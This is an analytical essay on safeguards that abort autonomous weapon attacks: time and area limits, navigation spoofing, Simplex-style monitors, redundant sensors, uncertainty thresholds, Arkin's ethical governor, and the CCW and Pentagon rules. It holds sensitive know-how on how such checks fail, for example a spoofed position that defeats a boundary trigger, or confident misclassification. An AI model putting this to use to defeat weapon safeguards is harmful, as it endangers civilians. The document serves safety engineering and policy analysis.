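A defender of simple limits could answer that the bus should never have been in the area. The ICRC would consider activating a weapon against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. A law-abiding user would therefore choose another place or another weapon. This answer is legally sound, but it makes the user's forecast the main safeguard, and neither the time limit nor the boundary will correct a wrong forecast. Such forecasts are most reliable at sea or over closed military ground. In a town they may fail within minutes,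 so the view would rule out most uses of autonomous weapons there.

### The area boundary

A boundary check can fail if the weapon miscalculates its position, even though the check looks almost as simple as a timer. The software only compares coordinates with a stored outline. A designer could prove that comparison correct for every possible position without showing that the weapon has calculated its own position correctly.

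The weapon also steers by the calculated position. Suppose an autopilot must keep a drone inside a square five kilometres wide. As long as the autopilot works, the drone will leave the square only if its position estimate is wrong, and a trigger that relies on the same estimate will still show it inside. The trigger's coverage of navigation errors is therefore close to zero, as it was for a trigger that reused the targeting recogniser's label. It can catch only other problems, such as a strong wind or a stuck rudder that pushes the drone out while its estimate remains accurate.

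How a position estimate fails depends on its source. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so weak at the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. This jamming is usually noticeable because the receiver loses its fix, and a designer can make that loss an abort condition.

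Spoofing is more dangerous for a boundary trigger because the opponent's counterfeit signals may make the receiver report a wrong position without warning. An error of three kilometres in the reported position could take the drone out of its area while the trigger calculates that it is still inside. Encrypted military signals are harder to forge, but an opponent can still record them and rebroadcast them with a delay. The ICRC lists GPS spoofing among the countermeasures that users of precision-guided munitions must consider.

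Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so an opponent cannot jam or spoof it by radio. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the weapon's motion, and software adds up the movements from a known starting point, so errors accumulate too. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of about ½bt² after time t. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a cheap sensor, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute, 450 metres after five, and several kilometres after twenty. Better instruments drift far less but can cost more than a small drone.

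A designer can have the weapon compare its satellite and inertial positions and abort if they disagree too much. This should catch a sudden false jump, but an opponent who shifts the satellite position slowly may stay within the error allowed for the inertial system, which grows throughout the flight.

Where satellite signals are unreliable, a weapon can match camera images to a map, as the Zaporizhzhia drone did with its stored terrain images. The software picks out patterns such as road junctions and looks for the best fit in its stored images. Between fits, it estimates movement from frame to frame. Radio jamming does not affect this method, but the boundary now depends on recognising a place. Snow, shell damage or a row of identical apartment blocks can produce a confident match with the wrong location.

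Dusk or a dirty lens can degrade both the map matching and the target recogniser. One cause could then bring the drone to the wrong street, make the bus look like a carrier, and give the boundary trigger a false position inside the permitted area. A separate downward-facing camera would solve the dirty lens problem but not the low light problem.

A timer can also set a crude boundary without any positioning equipment. A drone that flies at no more than 150 km/h can travel at most 50 kilometres in twenty minutes, plus whatever the wind adds. But to keep the drone within five kilometres of its launch point, the timer would have to end the flight after two minutes, and it cannot keep the drone away from a particular street.

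| Basis for the boundary | Main ways it fails | Do the same causes degrade target recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Jamming and spoofing | Not directly |
| Inertial sensors | Error that grows during the flight | Not directly |
| Camera images matched to a map | Darkness, dirt on the lens, changed or similar-looking ground | Darkness and dirt do |
| Clock and maximum speed | Wind, and a limit too loose for most missions | No |

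Rocket launches show how a boundary trigger can avoid depending on the navigation it checks. A rocket that leaves its planned corridor could fall on a town, so launch operators fit a flight-termination system that shuts down the engines or destroys the vehicle. In the older arrangement, ground radars track the rocket independently and a safety officer sends the command by radio. Newer autonomous systems make the decision on board. They typically have their own satellite receivers, inertial sensors, processors and batteries, so they can still estimate the rocket's position if the guidance computer miscalculates it. They compare their estimate with limits that engineers stored before launch.

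Even there, the separation has limits. Both sets of receivers may use the same satellites, which is one reason to include inertial sensors. A correct command must also take effect. When the termination system fired on SpaceX's first full Starship rocket in April 2023, the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up.

A small drone could carry a second satellite receiver and a cheap inertial sensor, although a separate processor and battery would leave less weight for its fuel or warhead. The drone would also face opponents who try to deceive it, which launch operators seldom have to consider. A rocket's termination system does not detect people on the ground. Safety staff instead close sea areas and airspace before the launch, much as the ICRC wants users to choose a setting without civilians.

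### Time, area and self-deactivation in the UN talks

Countries have negotiated over such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. A Group of Governmental Experts worked from a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Under the version of 18 December 2025, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

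Under the draft, states should ensure that people can switch a weapon off in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone without antennas could comply with a self-destruct timer alone. The draft does not require the mechanism to be independent of targeting, nor does it specify what should trigger it or how the weapon should determine its position. A drone that used one camera both to find its targets and to locate its perimeter could apparently comply.

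In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC objected that the July draft of the text no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and asked states to restore the restriction. The version from the previous December had used the looser phrase "military objects". The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the adoption that it understood one paragraph to permit autonomous navigation and self-protection within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, the weapon itself could calculate whether it was still inside its perimeter.

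The following week, delegations discussed the report at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria regretted that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and maintained that autonomous weapons offer large advantages under humanitarian law.

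The review conference ended on 21 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), its 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, although nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and other large arms producers weakened the agreement. States left open whether any future rules would be binding, and until they settle that, a time limit, a perimeter or a self-destruct mechanism is compulsory only where existing humanitarian law or a country's own rules require it.

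## The view that separate sensors and models are independent enough

A time limit or a map boundary cannot stop an attack on a bus inside the permitted area. Many safety engineers would therefore add a second channel that can react to a wrong target and is different enough from the first that one mistake rarely defeats both. They would accept some dependence between the channels if joint misses were rare enough for the purpose.

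Let c be how many times more often the two channels miss together than they would if their failures were independent:

P(both miss) = c × pA × pB

In the earlier example, each channel missed 2% of demands. The value of c was about 11 for the two separately built recognisers and 50 for the single shared one, which is the highest value possible at that miss rate. If the authority that approves the weapon would accept 2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 demands, c could be as high as 5. At that limit, the two channels' misses would have a correlation of about 0.08, and the trigger would have to catch 90% of the policy's errors.

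Someone has to choose the acceptable level. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives commercial aviation's benchmark for "extremely improbable" failures as one per billion flight hours. Weapons law contains no comparable figure.

The designs behind this view come mainly from aircraft and cars, and applying them to an abort trigger is an inference. Cummings (2026) supports the comparison in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*. She expects AI weapons to have reliability problems similar to those of self-driving cars, including hidden failure modes that only real-world testing reveals. Even so, remedies that work in cars may not work in weapons.

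### A complex controller with a simple checker

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce run time assurance, in which a simple mechanism monitors a controller that engineers cannot fully verify and overrides it when necessary. The controller in the F-16 was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

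The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois pioneered. It has a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. At each step the primary controller outputs a proposed action. The monitor calculates where that action would take the system and whether the backup controller could still keep it safe from there. If it could, the switch lets the action through; otherwise, the switch sends the backup controller's command.

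The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent it. If a drone flying at 150 km/h needs three seconds to turn clear of a bus, the monitor has to trigger the turn at least 125 metres away, when the bus is still small in the image.

Engineers of self-driving cars often use a related arrangement called doer-checker. The doer plans and drives, and the checker tests each plan against a few rules and can veto it. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, also give the checking side a simplified ability to drive, because a car that simply stops in a tunnel or a fast lane creates a new danger. In a weapon, the targeting software and policy would be the doer, and the abort trigger would be the checker. The weapon's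 backup action might be to steer towards open ground or disarm the warhead.

Engineers can focus verification on the small part. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work does not get harder as the primary controller becomes more complex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends a Simplex-style monitor and a verified safe controller to complement testing before deployment, particularly where engineers cannot verify a whole learned system.

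But the monitor needs a correct description of the situation, which engineers call the state. For the F-16, the state was its position, speed and attitude, which the system compared with a stored terrain map. The pilot's blackout affected none of these. For a weapon, the state includes what kind of object is ahead. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, observe that traditional monitors are often designed on the assumption that the perception software's estimate of the state is correct. If a trigger of this kind receives the label "carrier" for the bus, the drone will hit the bus even if the trigger's switching logic is provably correct.

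Designers add checks on the monitor's inputs. A failed navigation unit could make the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground, so the software looks for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range. Such checks can detect a dead sensor or an impossible altitude, but they would not detect the wrong label, because "carrier" is a valid value.

### A guard that shares its input

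In a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. One template covers a machine-learning sensor with guards that start a recovery action when the sensor or its surroundings go outside set limits. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that one cause can make both the sensor and a guard fail if they rely on a similar stream of input data, so the developers have to analyse how separate the two are.

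According to the template, a different type of input data provides "some defence", and the guard can also run on a separate computer. Alternatively, the developers can accept some dependence if they justify the amount and allow for it when they state their confidence in the system.

Five independent sensors that each detect 90% of objects would detect 99.1% by majority vote. Bloomfield and colleagues consider full independence unlikely, so developers would need evidence of how dependent the sensors could be. Rain may degrade all five sensors, but their errors will probably differ, so comparing their outputs would reveal the errors. But all five may fail in the same way on an object absent from the training data. For a weapon, that object could be a bus with a cage on its roof to protect it from drones.

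The shared part can be small. Sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system, as in the A330 accident that Littlewood and Rushby describe. In a drone, the step that shrinks each camera frame could be such a point, even if the two recognisers came from different suppliers.

Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because they need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor. They mention one simple guard, a photocell that detects when the light is too poor for a drone to fly. On a weapon, a photocell could prevent attacks at dusk without recognising anything, but it would not prevent an attack on an unfamiliar bus in good light.

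### Degrees of separation

The table lists the main ways to separate an abort trigger from targeting, from least to most separate. Each arrangement also removes most of the common causes of failure that the rows above it remove. In all of them, the trigger and targeting still share the processor, battery and control surfaces unless the designer duplicates those too.

| Trigger uses | Common causes it removes | Common causes that remain |
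|---|---|---|
| The same recogniser output with a second rule | Mistakes in the policy's rule or target profile | Recognition errors, unless another part of the output exposes them |
| Shared early layers with a separate final classifier | Errors in the last layers of the targeting network | Any detail that the early layers discard |
| The same camera with a separate model | Flaws in what one network has learned | Dirt, darkness, glare and too few pixels |
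| Separate cameras and models trained on the same labels | Dirt on one lens, or a fault in one camera | Darkness, labelling mistakes and objects missing from the training data |
| A sensor with different physics, for the same question | Darkness and glare, if the second sensor is thermal or radar | Objects that resemble the target in both kinds of data, and a shared list of classes |
| Different physics and a different question | Most mistakes about class | A wrong aim point, and cover that hides people from both sensors |

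A second rule can still help when the label is wrong, because a detector returns a box as well as a label. The software can estimate the object's length from the box and an estimate of its distance. A city bus is about 12 metres long and many armoured carriers are under 8, so a rule against attacking anything longer than 9 metres could prevent an attack on a bus mislabelled as a carrier. Ferreira and colleagues describe similar monitors for cars, which flag boxes of unusual size or objects that keep appearing and disappearing between frames. The length rule would not protect a van the size of a carrier, and it fails if the distance estimate is wrong.

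Sharing early layers saves computing power on a small drone. These layers turn pixels into features such as edges and textures, which a final classifier interprets. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a comparable connection in a self-driving car with a learned obstacle detector and a separate checker. As long as the checker works, a faulty detector alone cannot cause an unsafe action. But if the checker also takes data from a stage that feeds the detector, and both that stage and the detector are faulty, the probability of an unsafe action rises from zero to f1 × f3. f1 is the probability that a fault in the detector leads to an unsafe action, and f3 is the probability that the fault in the early stage spreads to the checker. If f1 is 0.8 and f3 is 0.5, the probability of an unsafe action is 0.4.

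Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit such connections. Their proof shows that the guarantee is lost, but not how large f3 is in practice. An engineer who only needs c to be below 5 could still accept shared layers if tests showed that faults rarely spread through them.

They do let the checker use the driving network's estimate of the lane boundaries, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. This definition of independence concerns only the flow of data. It doesn't exclude a common cause of error further back, since both outputs come from the same sensors and driving network. The guarantee applies only when the lane estimate is correct, so it wouldn't cover a smear on the lens that spoiled both outputs.

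A fully separate model is worth having even if it learns from the same pictures, because two networks do not necessarily pick up the same features from one dataset. A second camera solves the problem of a dirty lens, but both models may still have learned from the same mistaken labels. If the labellers marked every vehicle with steel plates as a carrier, both networks may call a plated civilian truck a carrier, even in perfect light.

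Thermal cameras and radar work in the dark, so they can remove dusk as a common cause. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that backup sensors do not solve the problem of familiar objects in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck. They rate a second sensor highly for geometric tasks. For example, lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can check the outlines that a network draws in a camera image. They consider simple sensor signals inadequate for purely semantic tasks such as classification. A radar echo may give a truck's length accurately without showing whether the people inside are soldiers or a fleeing family.

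### Redundancy claims for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have relied on different sensors for years. Törngren and colleagues report that General Motors and Waymo claimed in safety documents that their cars had duplicates of all critical subsystems and diverse perception with overlapping fields of view. The documents gave little detail on how the cars would resolve disagreements between duplicated channels. A weapon designer could resolve such disagreements with the one-out-of-two rule.

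Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, builds one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and intends each to detect everything the car needs. Its engineers argued in 2017 that the errors of such subsystems need only be approximately independent, and used a factor much like c. If the factor is small, the company can test each subsystem separately, with far less driving than it would take to show directly that the whole system almost never fails. The engineers acknowledged that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but expected the resulting mistakes to differ, with cameras missing real objects and lidar reporting objects that are not there. This is plausible, but only measurements of joint errors can confirm it.

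Different sensors also help little if they feed the same later software. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that radar and lidar had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The car had several kinds of sensor but only one channel for deciding what she was and where she was going. It also had Volvo's own emergency braking as a separate check, but Uber had disabled this while its software was driving.

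### A physical question in place of a semantic one

A car can avoid a collision without classifying the obstacle. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which shares several authors with *Synergistic Simplex*, describes software that needs only the obstacle's distance, within a known margin of error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

The checker that Bansal and colleagues use works on this principle. It groups lidar points into objects by their geometry, and its designers can prove that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the checker would be guaranteed to detect anything at least 0.7 metres tall at 50 metres. That includes a standing adult but not someone lying on the road. The designers use this limit to calculate how fast the car can go and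 still stop in time. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away.

To test the checker in a simulator, the researchers made the driving network behave as if the road were empty. The car hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. When the researchers moved the obstacle to the next lane, where it was harmless, the car completed only one run in ten because the checker kept stopping it. It completed seven in ten when the checker also used lane boundaries from the driving network. These were small tests with an obstacle always close to the lane, so they do not give a rate for ordinary traffic.

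A weapon could have a similar check that uses thermal images or radar to detect anything warm and moving near the aim point. For example, it might abort if anything at least 5°C warmer than its surroundings moves more than a metre within 30 metres of that point. Engineers can test a detector against this rule without deciding who counts as a civilian. An unfamiliar type of bus or a wrong label would not directly affect the result.

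The check would miss people who are standing still, behind a wall, or on ground as warm as their bodies. The people near the wall in Zaporizhzhia were reportedly sheltering, so they may not have been moving much. Distance also limits the check. If a thermal camera has 640 pixels across a 32-degree view, each pixel covers about 0.44 metres at 500 metres, so an adult at that distance is about one pixel wide and four pixels tall.

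The check would also miss the passengers on the bus, because metal and ordinary window glass block the heat radiation that thermal cameras typically detect. The bus itself is warm and moving, but so is an armoured carrier. If the check counts the target, it will abort almost every attack on a moving vehicle. If it ignores the target, it protects only bystanders, and it needs the target's outline, which would probably come from the targeting recogniser and so reintroduce a shared source of error. Suppose people are visibly moving near 6 of the 20 vehicles that the policy wrongly attacks. The physical check is more independent than a second recogniser, but even a perfect one would leave 14 wrongful attacks because it covers only those 6 cases. A second recogniser whose misses had a correlation of 0.3 with the policy's would leave 6.3.

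Parked targets avoid the problem of the moving vehicle, but most have soldiers around them. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 lawful attacks on parked artillery, and in 600 of them crew members, animals or vehicles are moving near the gun. A perfect detector would trigger an abort in all 600, so a better sensor cannot reduce that number. In the earlier example, a recogniser that wrongly rejected 2% of lawful targets prevented only 20 attacks. Ferreira and colleagues similarly object that cars that stop for every object they sense are too conservative.

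The physical check is most useful where the user expects nobody to be present, such as around an unmanned radar station on a remote hill, because it would rarely abort a lawful attack there. It could also support the simple limits by testing the user's forecast during the flight. A shepherd walking past the station would contradict the forecast, and the weapon would not need to classify what it had detected.

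### Brimstone

Brimstone, a British air-launched missile used against armoured vehicles, already has some ability to reject wrong targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) describe its Dual-Mode version in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Before launch, the operator assigns a search area and has to assess whether civilians or friendly forces there would be at risk. The missile then searches that area for objects that match a programmed target type. It reportedly uses high-resolution radar images to identify buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a defence website for this claim and give no error rate.

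Radar works in the dark, so dusk would not degrade Brimstone's images as it does a camera's. But the missile rejects a bus as part of its targeting decision, so the rejection is not a second check on that decision. If the radar image of a bus matches the profile of an armoured vehicle, that match starts the attack and also prevents the abort condition from being met.

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that most loitering weapons destroy themselves if they find no relevant target, and according to public accounts, Brimstone has a similar feature. This feature also depends on the targeting recogniser. If the recogniser wrongly rejects every tank in the area, the missile destroys itself and is wasted. If it wrongly accepts a bus, the missile treats the bus as a target and does not self-destruct. The feature therefore cannot prevent attacks on targets the recogniser has wrongly accepted. Its purpose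 is to keep a live missile from flying beyond its area or landing unexploded. The search limit may depend on a clock or a position estimate, neither of which requires the radar to identify targets.

An operator can also guide Brimstone with an external laser. In principle, a designer could require the laser spot and the radar match to coincide, so that a wrong match alone could not lead to an attack. This would add a person's view of the target, but only while someone can keep a laser on it. Without the laser, the missile operates on its own after launch.

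The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile has the same basic structure with a different sensor. It compares infrared images of ships with models that operators build from photographs, and its manufacturer, Kongsberg, says the chance of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero. A second channel for such a missile could be a radio receiver for the identification signals that most large civilian ships broadcast. The receiver would not use the infrared sensor or the library of ship models. It would not detect a civilian ship whose transmitter was off, and an enemy warship could avoid attack by broadcasting a false signal.

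## The view that one perception system should stop when unsure

Every extra channel adds weight and cost to a weapon and can cause false aborts. A designer could instead put all the effort into one good perception system that also estimates how likely it is to be wrong. The weapon would abort unless that system was nearly certain. The abort trigger would still share its sensors and recogniser with targeting, but it would respond to the system's confidence as well as to its label.

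A Pentagon directive, a robot design by Ronald Arkin and machine-learning research on uncertainty all support this view. The idea that they can be combined to solve the problem of shared failure is an inference. The law of war also covers doubt. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and a similar presumption protects objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

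A short calculation shows how much certainty to demand. Let p be the probability that an attack is lawful, and suppose that a wrongful attack is L times as bad as the loss of a lawful one. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L if the weapon attacks and p if it aborts, so attacking is better only if:

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful abort (L = 99), attacking requires more than 99% certainty. No treaty sets L, and it depends on the mission. If a ship's defences wrongly abort the interception of a missile, the crew may die, so L could be close to 1 and the threshold close to 50%. Stopping when unsure therefore suits weapons that search for targets better than weapons that intercept incoming fire.

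### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described an "ethical governor" in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. He later built a prototype in simulation with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. The name refers to the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. Arkin's governor sits between the policy and the weapon's trigger and blocks any lethal action that breaks a stored constraint. The weapon does not fire unless every check supports an attack.

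The checks run in a fixed order. Before they begin, a person must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack must be militarily necessary. The governor first tests whether the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty. It then checks prohibitions from the law of war, such as a ban on attacking a target close to a cultural landmark, and a single violation stops the attack. If there is no violation, it looks for a rule of engagement that requires an attack on this target. Finally, it estimates the harm to civilians and searches for the munition and release point that would cause the least. If even that harm is too great relative to the target's military value, the governor blocks the attack.

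In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked it from firing. Arkin based the scenario on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which American forces held back from such a strike. He thought robots could be more cautious than soldiers because a robot doesn't need to protect itself and can wait when it is unsure what it has found.

The governor works from statements such as "target identified" and "landmark nearby", not from images. Other software has to supply these statements, and Arkin did not claim to have solved the problem of recognising targets. If the recogniser labels a bus a carrier, the prohibitions do not apply, the rule of engagement does, and the harm estimate omits the passengers. That one error makes all the later checks wrong, and only the test of certainty could still stop the attack. The governor's protection against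 recognition errors therefore depends on how well the weapon measures the uncertainty of its identifications.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), has a similar rule for stopping. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

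This rule covers the bus only if the "other constraints" include the class of target, which is a reasonable reading. Even then, the weapon needs a way to detect that it cannot meet the constraint. A clock can do this for a time limit, but a constraint on target class requires some measure of uncertainty, which the rule does not specify. A drone without antennas cannot ask an operator, so it would have to terminate the engagement.

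The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks do not need this approval, and the directive does not apply to mines.

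The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year afterwards, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public.

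It is therefore unclear whether the rule for stopping will survive. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, but also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might cause incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. But the directive, like the ICRC, defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no human intervention after activation, so the directive does not ensure that someone is available to resolve uncertainty in the weapon's perception.

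### Three ways to measure doubt

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. A recogniser typically gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the weapon attacks only if the score for a permitted target is high enough. If the recogniser returns 0.80 for carrier, 0.15 for bus and 0.05 for truck, a weapon with a threshold of 0.99 aborts, even though carrier is by far the most likely label.

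This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 99 of every 100 objects with a score of 0.99 really are carriers. Uncorrected scores often aren't. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their unadjusted scores cannot detect failures. Developers can adjust the scores using a separate set of labelled images, but this corrects only the average. Suppose that 1,000 objects score 0.99, and that 990 are carriers and 10 are buses with steel plates on their sides. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the recogniser is wrong about every plated bus. Calibration may also fail in fog or darkness, where networks are often overconfident.

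A different approach is to look for inputs unlike the training data. A detector can average the network's features for each class in the training set, then measure how far a new image's features lie from the nearest average. If the distance exceeds a limit, the weapon aborts, whatever label the recogniser gives. This could help with objects that belong to none of the recogniser's classes. Ferreira and colleagues describe a driving network whose training set had no class for dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road.

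But an unfamiliar input is not the same as an error. A carrier with snow on its roof may look unfamiliar and still get the right label, making the abort false, while an ordinary bus in good light may look familiar and get the wrong one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to evaluate such monitors by how many wrong predictions they detect instead of how many unusual images. They report that the best model is close to 91% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have little basis for flagging the 9% that are misclassified.

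The weapon can also keep several interpretations of a scene and attack only if all of them permit it. Suppose the recogniser gives a 97% probability that the target is a carrier and a 90% probability that nobody is nearby. If these judgements are independent, there are four interpretations:

| Interpretation | Probability | Does it permit an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier, nobody nearby | 87.3% | Yes |
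| Carrier, people nearby | 9.7% | No |
| Bus, nobody nearby | 2.7% | No |
| Bus, people nearby | 0.3% | No |

The software adds interpretations to the set, from the most likely down, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. At 90%, the set includes the top two, and the weapon aborts because people are nearby in one of them. At 85%, the top one is enough and the weapon attacks. If the attack would be lawful under every interpretation in the set, the probability that it is lawful is at least the chosen level, provided the recogniser's probabilities are right. The set works like a confidence threshold, but for the whole scene instead of one label.

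Thirty yes-or-no judgements would give about a billion interpretations, too many to list on a small computer in flight. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) gives a method that avoids listing them all. It starts from the most likely interpretation and changes one judgement at a time, always continuing from the most likely interpretation it has not yet examined. It also discards impossible combinations, such as a carton of eggs being both on the counter and in the fridge.

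### Interpretation sets under correlated errors

Azran and Keren's method treats the errors in separate judgements as independent, but one cause, such as poor lighting, can corrupt several judgements about the same image. They measured the effect on scenes of stacked blocks, groceries on tables and household rooms. The judgements came from GPT-4.1, a model that answers questions about images.

In the simulations, an event reversed the probabilities of a whole group of judgements at once, with a frequency that ranged from never to half the time. The software received the correct average probability of each judgement but no information about how the judgements were linked. It then built sets with a target probability of 90%.

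The sets contained the true state of the scene in 84% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of scene and how often the event occurred. The single most likely interpretation was right in as few as 3.8% of cases, in the grocery scenes where the event occurred half the time. In those scenes, the sets still contained the true state 86.8% of the time. However, the sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the size that a system with full knowledge of the correlation would have needed, and the median grocery set went from 22 interpretations to 88.

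This is encouraging for the view, because correlated errors led to more uncertainty instead of more wrong decisions. But the simulated software had unusually good information about its own errors. When the event reverses a judgement half the time, the average probability of that judgement is exactly 50%, whatever it was before. The software therefore started at 50% on the affected judgements, which naturally produced a large set. A recogniser trained without any examples of plated buses lacks this information and may return 99% for carrier. Azran and Keren describe the test as a synthetic sensitivity analysis, not as an estimate of how a real model's errors are correlated.

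### Errors that raise no doubt

All three methods can fail on a confident error. If the recogniser gives the bus a score of 0.995 for carrier, the bus passes a threshold of 0.99. If the early layers of the network have discarded the row of windows, the bus's features lie close to those of real carriers, and the detector of unfamiliar inputs does not flag it. An interpretation set with a target of 90% contains only "carrier" if the recogniser is also confident that nobody is nearby. The system computes its doubt signal from the same features as the label, so corrupted features can make the label wrong and the doubt low at the same time. An opponent may try to cause this. Ferreira and colleagues define an adversarial input as one altered to make a model fail with high confidence.

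Raising the confidence threshold removes the less confident errors first. The remaining errors have the highest scores, so a further test based on the same score will catch few of them unless it also stops most lawful attacks.

Defenders of the view can reply that many errors show up as doubt. Azran and Keren's main experiments, which used the models' real mistakes instead of simulated ones, support them. With GPT-4.1 and a target of 90%, the most likely interpretation was right in 79% of the block scenes, 29% of the grocery scenes and 52% of the household scenes. The sets contained the truth in 93%, 81% and 84%. So when the most likely interpretation was wrong, the set still included the truth at least 67% of the time for blocks and household rooms and 73% for groceries. The same calculation for six models on all three kinds of scene gives values from 20% to 93%, with only one of the eighteen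 below half.

If a weapon were unsure in 70% of the cases where it was wrong, and stopped each time, 6 of the 20 wrongful attacks in the earlier example would remain. That is about as good as adding a second recogniser whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the first, and it needs no extra sensor or supplier. But the 70% was measured on blocks and groceries, and the figure could be much higher or lower for vehicles at dusk. The 20% figure comes from Gemma 4 E2B on the block scenes. That is a small model, and a cheap drone may have to run a small model too.

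A higher coverage target catches more errors but makes the sets of interpretations larger. In a separate run on the grocery scenes with GPT-4.1, raising the target from 90% to 99% increased how often the sets included the truth from 78% to 96%, but the average set grew from 27 interpretations to 248. The attack could be forbidden under any of the added interpretations, so a weapon with a 99% coverage target would abort far more often, including when the attack was lawful.

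### The cost of false aborts

Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 approaches, of which 950 are lawful attacks and 50 should end in an abort. If uncertainty sets off the abort trigger in 10% of the lawful cases, the trigger stops 95 lawful attacks. If the weapon instead has two independent triggers, each with that same 10% rate and each able to stop it, a lawful attack goes ahead only when neither is set off. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the two triggers stop 19% of the 950 lawful attacks, or about 180.

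Correlated triggers stop fewer lawful attacks because their false aborts often coincide. The last column of the table is calculated as if all 50 necessary aborts happen.

| Trigger | Lawful attacks stopped | Share of all aborts that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One, with 1% false aborts | About 10 | 84% |
| One, with 10% false aborts | 95 | 34% |
| Two, with 10% each and a correlation of 0.3 | About 155 | 24% |
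| Two, with 10% each and independent | About 180 | 22% |

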